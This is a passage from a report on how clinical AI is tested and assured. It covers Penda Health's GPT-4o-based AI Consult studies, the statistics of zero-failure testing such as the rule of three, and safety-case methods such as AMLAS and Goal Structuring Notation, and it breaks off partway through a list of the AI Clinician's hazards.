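The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everybody or nobody. It shows that a model can have good performance figures and still cause harm, but not how often this happens. Passing external validation therefore does not guarantee that a model will improve care.

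Alerts can even affect which patients are counted as true cases. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both, which then makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and all the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

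### Aims that nobody can write down in full

Habli and colleagues argue that a specification cannot include everything clinicians want. If so, testers who check software against it can easily miss what it leaves out. In sepsis care, for example, doctors set the overall plan while nurses make minute-by-minute changes, and practice has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors. A system trained on older records could reproduce what doctors did at the time and still fall short of what doctors want today.

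Some aims become clear only when people try the system. At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes for possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's staff wrote a specification for a new version of the tool and then had to revise the design repeatedly.

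Penda first considered having the model check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. The tool also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking and recording all of them would have changed the clinics' practice too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A clinical guideline can list the right questions but not establish which are worth interrupting a busy clinician for.

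Automatic safety rules have the same weakness. In a small pilot reported in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), a physician reviewed 30 outputs that had passed such rules and judged 5 potentially harmful, all because of faulty clinical reasoning that the rules did not cover.

### Language models under different conditions

A language model can do many tasks, so its developer has even more settings to anticipate. Korom and colleagues noted in 2025 that evaluations of how well these models help with clinical decisions had so far been offline, often using written cases. Clinic notes often lack the complete information and clear prose of these cases.

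A model's results depend on how the hospital sets it up, even in a written test. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked some wrong answers as *high-risk errors*, meaning that they could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. The researchers also counted *dangerous overconfidence*, which mostly meant that a model kept choosing the same dangerous answer when asked again.

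| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
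| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Replacing the single search with the multi-step one would raise accuracy by about two points, but it would also slightly increase high-risk errors and return dangerous overconfidence to the level of a model with no references. A hospital that judged the change by accuracy alone might well call it an improvement. In the last two rows, one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but increased high-risk errors by about a third.

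When the researchers let three models vote, their combined answers were not consistently better than those of the best single model. Without references, all three models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of the questions.

The word "diverge" in the title is a little strong. Accuracy and safety improved together when the models received the clinician's explanation, which was by far the largest change in the study. They diverged on smaller differences, similar in size to those a hospital might face when choosing between two ways to set up a product.

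Wind and colleagues also calculated that the conditions explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for model family. The 45% figure probably overstates the effect of realistic choices, because two of the six conditions supplied an explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer, which no hospital could provide for a real patient. The questions were also far tidier than clinical work. Still, the results show that a safety figure for a model may not apply to a product built on it.

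### AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda's clinics have produced some of the best evidence on what happens when a language model is used in ordinary care. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but are licensed to diagnose and prescribe. The first version of AI Consult used GPT-4o, which had not been trained specifically on Kenyan patients. A clinical officer could press a button to send the model the visit notes and receive advice on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

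*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined how the tool performed between July and September 2024, when staff used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469, comparing the clinician's original notes, the model's advice and the final notes for each.

The reviewers judged that 99% of the model's responses agreed entirely or mostly with local guidelines and that 86% were helpful, but 3.4% contained fabricated or inaccurate content. Some of these errors came from the setting. The model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition", and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower levels are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

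The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Only 14 responses in the whole sample did not agree with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses did. A developer could therefore accurately advertise "99% agreement with guidelines" without disclosing most of the potential harm.

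What clinicians did with the advice matters as much as its quality:

- They made no changes because of the advice in 62% of the consultations.
- In 118 consultations, they changed their notes in a way that fully or partly removed a risk to the patient.
- In 362, they went ahead with a risky plan even though the model had given them helpful guidance.
- Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared fully or partly in the final notes.

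The researchers counted clinicians as acting on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. Part of this gap may have a fairly innocent explanation. When the researchers reviewed the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such advice could appear in the final notes without the clinician changing anything, whereas good advice usually required a change.

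Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have used the tool more for difficult cases. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

According to Korom and colleagues, Penda's quality team audited 100 cases soon after the first version came into use and found no unsafe advice. A later review rated 7.8% of responses harmful. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would have been extremely unlikely to find none, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A developer's claim that reviewers found no unsafe advice therefore means little unless the developer also explains who the reviewers were and what they counted as unsafe.

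### What trials, simulations and tests at several sites can capture

The best answer to all these problems is to test in conditions closer to practice, as Penda did. In January 2025 it introduced a second version of AI Consult, which checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the tool could point them out, which a test on old records could not have shown. The share of their visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%.

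*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial. In the trial, 103 clinical officers worked either with or without the second version and saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

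The tool did not appear to cause serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare cases. Reviewers examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe. They considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 716 cases, so good advice often went unused in this version too.

The physicians who read the notes saw fewer errors, but the trial could not confirm that patients did better as a result. The model's score on a medical examination could not have provided either finding.

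Testing at several hospitals shows how much performance varies between them. For Epic's second version, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but a fifth hospital cannot tell from that range where its own result would fall. An editorial, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, adds that external validation usually uses old data, so it cannot show whether the necessary information will be available when the clinician needs it or whether she will use the prediction.

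Simulations include the clinician in the test. Researchers can plant dangerous errors without hurting anyone, as they did in the simulated intensive care unit. Google has tested an AI system called G-AMIE with simulated patients. According to Agweyu and colleagues, nurse practitioners and physician associates who used the system appeared to do better than physicians with more training. But simulated patients have only the problems that the scriptwriters thought to include.

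| Problem | Records from several hospitals | Simulation with clinicians | Randomised trial in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Rarely detected, because the records share the gap | Detected if the script includes it | Effect on patients measured, but not the cause |
| Different patients | Variation between sites measured | Hardly addressed | Addressed for patients like those in the trial |
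| Equipment and workflow | Not addressed | Partly addressed | Addressed for the trial's clinics |
| Shortcuts | Detected if researchers exclude data from after clinicians acted | Hardly addressed | Lack of benefit measured, if the trial is large enough |
| Changes in care | Not addressed | First reactions observed | Addressed for as long as the trial lasts |
| Unwritten aims | Not addressed | Some discovered | Some discovered, if researchers measure the right outcomes |

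A randomised trial is the most complete test, mainly because its control group shows what would have happened without the system, but such trials are rare. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of prediction models in use, found only a handful of studies that had randomised groups of clinicians or wards. It also found that many reports leave out how the researchers designed the screen, set the alert threshold or trained the staff, so a hospital that wants the same results may not know what to copy.

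A trial's result also depends on where the trial was run and which version of the software it tested. Penda is a private urban network with regular audits and good digital records, and the trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed measure of what the technology can do. A rural public clinic that installed AI Consult with a newer model might get better advice than Penda's clinicians did but might lack the laboratory tests and drugs to act on it.

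## How much a limited number of cases can show

Even a developer who tests in the right clinic, on the right kind of patient, can test only a limited number of cases, and Drabiak warns that there may be too few. How much a given number of cases can show is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and it is often less than a clean result suggests.

### A test with no serious errors

If a developer checks 300 recommendations from a dosing system and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because the developer may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no serious error is 1 − *p* in one case and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* independent cases. For 300 cases, that chance is almost zero if the true rate is 5%, but 22% if it is 0.5%.

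The *95% upper limit* is the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an adverse event occurs in none of *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. By this rule, 300 cases without an event support a claim of "under 1%". A claim of "under 1 in 100,000", like the one Pieces advertised, needs about 300,000 such cases.

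Finding even one serious error makes a large difference:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper limit after 300 cases | Cases needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

A developer who finds an error will normally fix it, but the cases handled correctly before the fix were tests of a different version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software. Nuclear engineers therefore restart the count of error-free cases from zero, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, a paper on testing reactor shutdown software.

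Bishop and Povyakalo also list the conditions that the international safety standard IEC 61508 sets for using the bound. The mix of test cases must match the mix in use, the tests must be independent of one another, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. Tests of clinical AI often fall short on all of these.

### Small subgroups and untested patients

A test of 3,000 cases with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only for a similar mix of patients. If 5% of the test patients were on dialysis, that group had only 150 cases, and its upper limit is 2%, or 20 times higher. A kidney ward that relied on the 0.1% would be using a figure based almost entirely on patients who were not on dialysis.

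Bishop and Povyakalo work through a more extreme example. Software passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but only six of the tests belong to one rare class of event. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% if that class is equally rare in use, but 4% if the class makes up 10.2% of cases in use. Another 300 tests of the rare class without a failure would lower the 4% limit to 0.22%.

Some patients may be unlike anyone in the test, for any of the reasons in the previous section. If *q* is their share of all cases in use, the tests provide no evidence about them, and in the worst case the system gets every one of them wrong. The upper limit is then:

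*q* + (1 − *q*)(3/*n*)

With *q* = 2% and 3,000 clean tests, this comes to 2.1%. Running 30,000 tests of the same kind would lower it only to 2.01%, and no number of them could bring it below 2%. If the developer also tests the system on 60 patients of the untested kind and it makes no serious error, the limit for this group falls to 5%. Because these patients are only 2% of all cases, they then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method, the limit for all patients falls to about 0.1%.

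It is hard to know which 60 patients to look for. The hospital also has to estimate *q*, and the rule of three applies to that estimate too. If the hospital compares its last 150 patients with those in the developer's test and finds nobody unusual, it can conclude only that *q* is probably below 2%.

Assuming that the system fails on every unfamiliar patient may seem too pessimistic. If it were wrong for at most one in ten of them, the limit in the example would be 0.3%. That assumption may well be realistic, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the test, such as from a design that withholds a recommendation when a patient's data fall outside the range the developer has tested.

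### Repeated cases, wrong reference answers and reused tests

Three thousand scans from 300 patients, with ten scans each, provide fewer than 3,000 independent cases, because a system that misreads one patient's unusual anatomy will probably do so every time. If each patient's ten scans always succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 300 cases, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the results are only partly correlated, statisticians commonly divide the number of scans by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of scans per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 scans are equivalent to about 545 independent cases, and the limit is roughly 0.55%.

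Testers rarely know how correlated the test results are. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. This is worth doing because even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

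The upper limit also depends on reviewers recognising serious errors. If they catch 80% of them, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean cases rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if they never catch a certain kind of error, no number of cases can put an upper limit on its rate. For example, the 100 clean cases in Penda's first audit of AI Consult give an upper limit of 3%, well below the 7.8% that later reviewers found, probably using a stricter standard.

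Mistakes in the reference diagnosis can also make a system look worse than it is. If the reference is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect system will appear to be wrong in 2% of them. Developers can ask experts to recheck the cases where the system and the reference disagree, but this won't reveal cases where both are wrong in the same way.

Hospitals also need to know what kind of errors a developer found. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides when to intervene in a self-driving car. They show that a failure log that doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. "Four errors in 50,000 cases" has the same weakness if the reader can't tell how many of the errors were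 missed cancers. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Similarly, a patient who recovers after receiving the AI's recommended dose might have recovered on another one. Their model does not account for this uncertainty about the right answer.

Finally, the bound applies to one test of one finished version. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 300 cases, and each has a true serious error rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in the test. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will make none, and the developer will want to sell that version. A simple correction for choosing among 20 versions doubles the bound to about 6/*n*, or 2% here. No such simple correction exists if the developer studied the errors and adjusted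 each version to avoid them. The safest solution is to test the chosen version on new cases, as the AI Clinician's researchers did after choosing among their 500 candidate models.

### What prior knowledge can add

The calculations so far have used only the test results. A hospital usually knows more, such as how the developer built the system and how similar products have performed. In Bayesian inference, the assessor uses this knowledge to assign a *prior* probability to each possible error rate, then updates these probabilities using the test results.

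Imagine a hospital committee that considers only two possibilities. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a system makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 cases and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 of 100. A clean test of 300 cases has a 97% chance of happening if the system is good and a 5% chance if it is bad. The committee's confidence that the system is good should therefore rise to:

(0.9 × 0.97) ÷ (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4%

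This large increase in confidence depends heavily on the error rate the committee assumed for a bad system. If it had assumed an error in 1 of 1,000 cases, a bad system would also have passed the test 74% of the time, and the committee's confidence would have risen only from 90% to 92%.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only part of a prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an expert states a single belief, such as being 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief, which places 99% of the probability at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% at whatever rate gives the worst result.

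Before any testing, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. If *x* is the expert's doubt and *y* is the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure in the next case is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*, or 1.05% in this example, with nearly all of it due to the 1% doubt. One case without a failure rules out a system that always fails, so after testing, the worst possibility is a lower failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures in the test. The table applies their formula to experts with different levels of confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%).

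| Expert's prior confidence | Worst-case chance of failure before testing | After 50 clean cases | After 300 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.05% | 0.057% | 0.051% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 0.13% | 0.063% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.60% | 0.14% |

These figures are the chance of failure in the next case, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% limits above. They show that 50 cases can be very useful to someone who already has good reasons for confidence. But much of the reassurance comes from the expert's initial beliefs, since after the same 50 cases the doubtful expert's figure is ten times the confident one's. Even the confident expert's figure can never fall below 0.05%, however many clean cases follow, unless she specifies more of her initial beliefs.

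The method still requires representative, independent cases and reviewers who miss nothing. Its result is also conservative only for the claim the expert chose to assess. Salako and Muhammad explain that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so an expert who wants to know the chance of no failures in the next 1,000 patients has to redo the calculation.

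It is hard to say what would justify 99% confidence in a new clinical AI product. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, concludes that evidence other than operational testing would have to support very strong prior beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed in the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, all on sufficiently similar products, and few developers have such a record.

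### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as aircraft controls, for which the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing can expect only even odds that it will run for the same time again. To have even odds that it will survive a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which is more than 100,000 years.

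In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli concluded that testing would take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

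Finding and fixing faults does not overcome this limit, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

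Nobody expects a sepsis model to fail only once in a billion hours, so the argument is less of a problem for clinical AI. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. Many clinical systems fit this exception, since a computer can run them on years of stored patient records in a short time.

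But they add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which in medicine usually takes the most work. If a physician needs five minutes to check a recommendation, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A developer is far more likely to check 3,000. If hospitals then used the system for a million recommendations a year, finding no serious errors in those 3,000 could not rule out 1,000 serious errors annually.

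One solution is to claim less for the software and add a second safeguard. The original target for the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the reactor had a second, simpler protection system made of hardware. About 5,000 simulated demands later supported that figure. A developer of clinical AI might want the physician to serve as the second system, but a physician's check is much less predictable than simple hardware.

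### Recommended and actual test sizes

Researchers who validate clinical prediction models have long used a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who do not, or 200 of each for a detailed check of the predicted risks. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) advises against relying on this rule because the number needed depends on the model and the setting. It recommends deciding how precise each performance measure has to be, calculating the sample size for each one, and using the largest.

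Validating a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate would take 347 patients for a precise estimate of the AUC but 949 for *calibration*, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. In a simulation of 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

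Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add formulas for measures such as sensitivity:

patients needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (standard error² × prevalence)

If a developer expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants a 95% confidence interval ten percentage points wide (a standard error of 0.0255), the study needs about 1,380 patients when one in ten has the disease and about 6,900 when one in 50 does. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* reports that the developers of a tool that predicts falls in older people calculated that they needed at least 10,882 people for external validation. They had 81,685.

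The formula is less reliable when sensitivity is close to 100%, as Whittle and colleagues acknowledge. In the covid-19 example, it gives a sample size of only 42 patients for a sensitivity of 98.8%. About 19 of them would deteriorate, and even if the model identified all 19, the upper limit on the share it misses would be 15%. Using the largest of the calculated sample sizes, as both articles recommend, mostly avoids this problem.

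Many authorised devices have much less publicly reported testing. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the public summaries that gave one, and a quarter of those summaries reported 135 or fewer. (The article's abstract calls these training samples, but its results present them as the sizes of the studies in the summaries.) If a device made no errors on 300 patients, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1%. If only 30 of those patients had the disease, the upper limit on the share of cases it misses would be nearly 10%.

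Only 127 of the 691 summaries gave the number of sites, and the median among those was four. Suppose a developer tests a system at four randomly chosen hospitals and finds that it works properly at each. By the same formula as before, it could still fail at up to 53% of hospitals, and testing more patients at the same four would not lower that limit.

Trials of authorised devices are often small. Of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to such devices, 25 enrolled no more than 500 people, including nine that enrolled fewer than 100. Nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity.

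### Average benefit and rare harm

A developer could reasonably object that doctors use treatments without proof that rare harm never happens. They use many drugs with rare, serious side effects because patients do better with them on average, which is much easier to show. If a system cut the share of patients who receive the wrong treatment from 20% to 10%, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the covid-19 example, Riley and colleagues needed only 38 or 407 patients, depending on the risk threshold, to estimate *net benefit*, which weighs the good against the harm that comes from acting on a model's predictions. Even Littlewood and Strigini, who were very sceptical about claims of extreme reliability, accepted that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too.

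The upper limit can also mislead people choosing between options. A hospital might compare a new system's limit of 1%, after 300 cases without an error, with a known error rate of 0.5% in its current practice. If it rejected the new system on these grounds, it would be because the system was less tested, not because it was worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for encouraging this kind of comparison. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and that decision-makers should use everything they know and the full range of plausible rates.

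The number of clean cases a product needs depends on how much it helps, which is a good argument against demanding 300,000 from every product. Suppose a system prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients, and a clean test of 3,000 shows that it probably causes fewer than one. It would be worth using even if it caused one. But if the software only saves physicians some typing, one death per 1,000 would be far too many, so 3,000 clean cases would not be nearly enough.

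The argument is weaker when the benefit is rare or hard to measure. Penda's randomised trial was too small to establish whether AI Consult helped, because treatment rarely failed in either group. Detecting a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 17,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Developers can show a fall in clinicians' errors with far fewer cases, but they still have to show that fewer errors make patients healthier.

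An average can also hide harm to a small group of patients. If a system helped 95% of patients a little and seriously harmed the other 5%, a trial of 400 people would include about 20 who were susceptible to the harm, and perhaps ten of them would receive the AI's advice. The overall result could still be clearly positive, and a physician treating such a patient would find no warning in the published figures.

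## How a safety case for clinical AI is built

Developers start a safety case with the harms that average performance figures can hide. They list the ways a system could hurt someone, then explain why each is rare enough or mild enough to accept.

### From the claim to the remaining risk

A developer might build a safety case for software that recommends doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if a patient gets too much. The developer would begin by claiming that the software is acceptably safe for adults on general wards where the laboratory reports kidney function every day and a pharmacist checks each dose.

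Engineers and clinicians then look for hazards by following the information from the blood test to the injection. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) used a technique called SHARD, which applies five prompts to each flow of information: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For the vancomycin software, the prompt "late" might lead the team to consider a patient whose kidneys have started to fail since yesterday's normal result. The software still relies on that result and recommends a full dose. An accuracy test on complete records could easily miss this problem.

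The team rates each hazard by how likely it is and how badly it could hurt a patient. Hospitals seldom have enough data to calculate a probability, so teams often describe it in words instead. In the scale Jia and colleagues used, "significant" harm means death or permanent injury.

| Probability | Negligible harm | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Major risk | Major risk |
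| Medium | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Major risk |
| Low | Minor risk | Minor risk | Minor risk | Moderate risk |

Under their rules, a hospital must reduce any major risk. It must either reduce a moderate risk or show that the benefits outweigh it, and it can accept a minor one. Permanent kidney damage counts as significant harm, so the outdated blood result is a major risk if it happens now and then. Making it rare lowers the rating to moderate, and nothing in the table would lower it further.

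To reduce the risk, the developer turns the hazard into a *safety requirement*, a statement precise enough to test. Here, the software must withhold its dose recommendation if the latest kidney result is more than 24 hours old. The developer could run the software on 1,000 stored records with older results. If it withheld the recommendation every time, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.3% by the rule of three, as long as the records resembled those on the ward.

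The developer also writes down the assumptions and the remaining risk. This argument depends on pharmacists checking each dose, and it doesn't cover a patient whose kidneys fail within hours of a normal result. A hospital with no pharmacist at weekends could then see that the case does not apply to its wards.

### Drawing the argument

A long safety case is hard to check as prose, so engineers often draw the argument as a tree. Jia and colleagues used a common notation for this, Goal Structuring Notation, in which each shape has a fixed meaning.

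| Shape | Meaning | Vancomycin example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal: a claim that needs support | The risk from outdated kidney results is acceptable |
| Parallelogram | Strategy: how a claim divides into smaller ones | Consider each cause of an outdated result |
| Rounded box | Context | Adults on general wards |
| Oval marked "A" | Assumption | A pharmacist checks each dose |
| Circle | Solution: a reference to evidence | Results from the 1,000 stored records |
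| Diamond | Unfinished part of the argument | No evidence yet on weekend laboratory delays |

The main claim goes at the top, and each branch should end in a circle. A reader can work downwards, asking at each level whether the smaller claims would be enough to establish the larger one. She can also start with a piece of evidence and trace which claims would lose support if it were wrong. The drawing makes gaps easier to find, but critics of safety cases point out that a neat tree can still contain a bad argument.

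### Infusion pumps and the English standards

American regulators had some experience of safety cases before clinical AI became common. After tens of thousands of reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, the FDA proposed in 2010 that manufacturers include a safety case when they apply for clearance. It finalised this recommendation in 2014. A safety case is much easier to make for a pump than for a system like the AI Clinician, because the nurse sets the rate and everyone can agree on what the pump should have delivered.

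In England, the developer writes one safety case under DCB0129, and the hospital writes another under DCB0160. For example, the developer of vancomycin dosing software can show that it withholds a dose when the kidney result is old, but only the hospital can show that its laboratory usually sends results on time.

The standards date from 2009, and the current versions are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2. NHS England's background document for its review of the standards explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which means taking them into account. This is a little less strict than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which tells developers that following the standards is a legal requirement. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply with such standards, which has applied to health bodies since July 2025, and in February 2026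 it became possible to extend this duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* gives the dates of the public consultation as 29 June to 11 September 2026. Before it opened, 11 focus groups of developers, care providers and safety officers discussed what should change. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also supported stricter rules for riskier products and thought the existing means of enforcing the standards were too weak.

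Another problem, according to the background document, is that many developers now release small changes in short cycles instead of building a product once and delivering it. A hospital's safety case may therefore describe a version of the product that the hospital no longer has. Keeping the case up to date is part of the work after release.

### The York method for machine learning

DCB0129 sets out a process for managing risk, but it doesn't explain how to argue that a model trained on data is safe. Developers can build that argument with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that engineers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS was written for any industry, so the NHS added *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2023).

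The developer identifies the hazards of the whole system before starting on the model. The developer then works through the six stages of AMLAS, each with its own part of the safety argument and the evidence for it.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | What the NHS supplement adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the model's role and the safety requirements that apply to it | Ask clinicians to describe the setting; state the intended use |
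| 2. Safety requirements | Writes testable requirements for the model | Justify each performance measure; consider explanations and changes in patients over time |
| 3. Data management | Shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Look for bias, even in the hospital's own records |
| 4. Model learning | Builds the model and justifies the design choices | State the finished model's limits |
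| 5. Verification | Tests the model against the requirements on separate data | No specific addition |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in realistic situations | Agree who will monitor it and who will manage changes |

The NHS supplement warns developers not to confuse high performance with safe performance. A model may recognise the usual form of a disease very accurately but miss its rare variants, and its score may not reflect those errors because too few patients in the data had the variants. A developer who had named a rare variant as a hazard would have to report results for it separately.

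The supplement recommends involving clinicians in stages 1, 2, 3 and 6, but leaves the choice to the team's judgment. The list omits verification, which seems strange, since someone has to decide whether the model's answer would have harmed a patient, and the engineers may not know.

### The AI Clinician's four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The team included Komorowski, who had helped create the system, and Habli, who had used it two years earlier as an example of how hard such systems are to assure.

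With no agreed correct dose to test against, they looked for doses that are dangerous on almost any view. The researchers used the literature and the opinions of expert clinicians to define four of these, covering too much and too little of each treatment:

- **A.** The patient has low blood pressure and gets no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Untreated low pressure can lead to organ failure and death.
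- **B.** The patient has high blood pressure and gets the maximum dose of vasopressor, which could cause bleeding or a stroke.
- **C.** The patient has low blood pressure, probably has too little fluid in the circulation, and gets no fluid.
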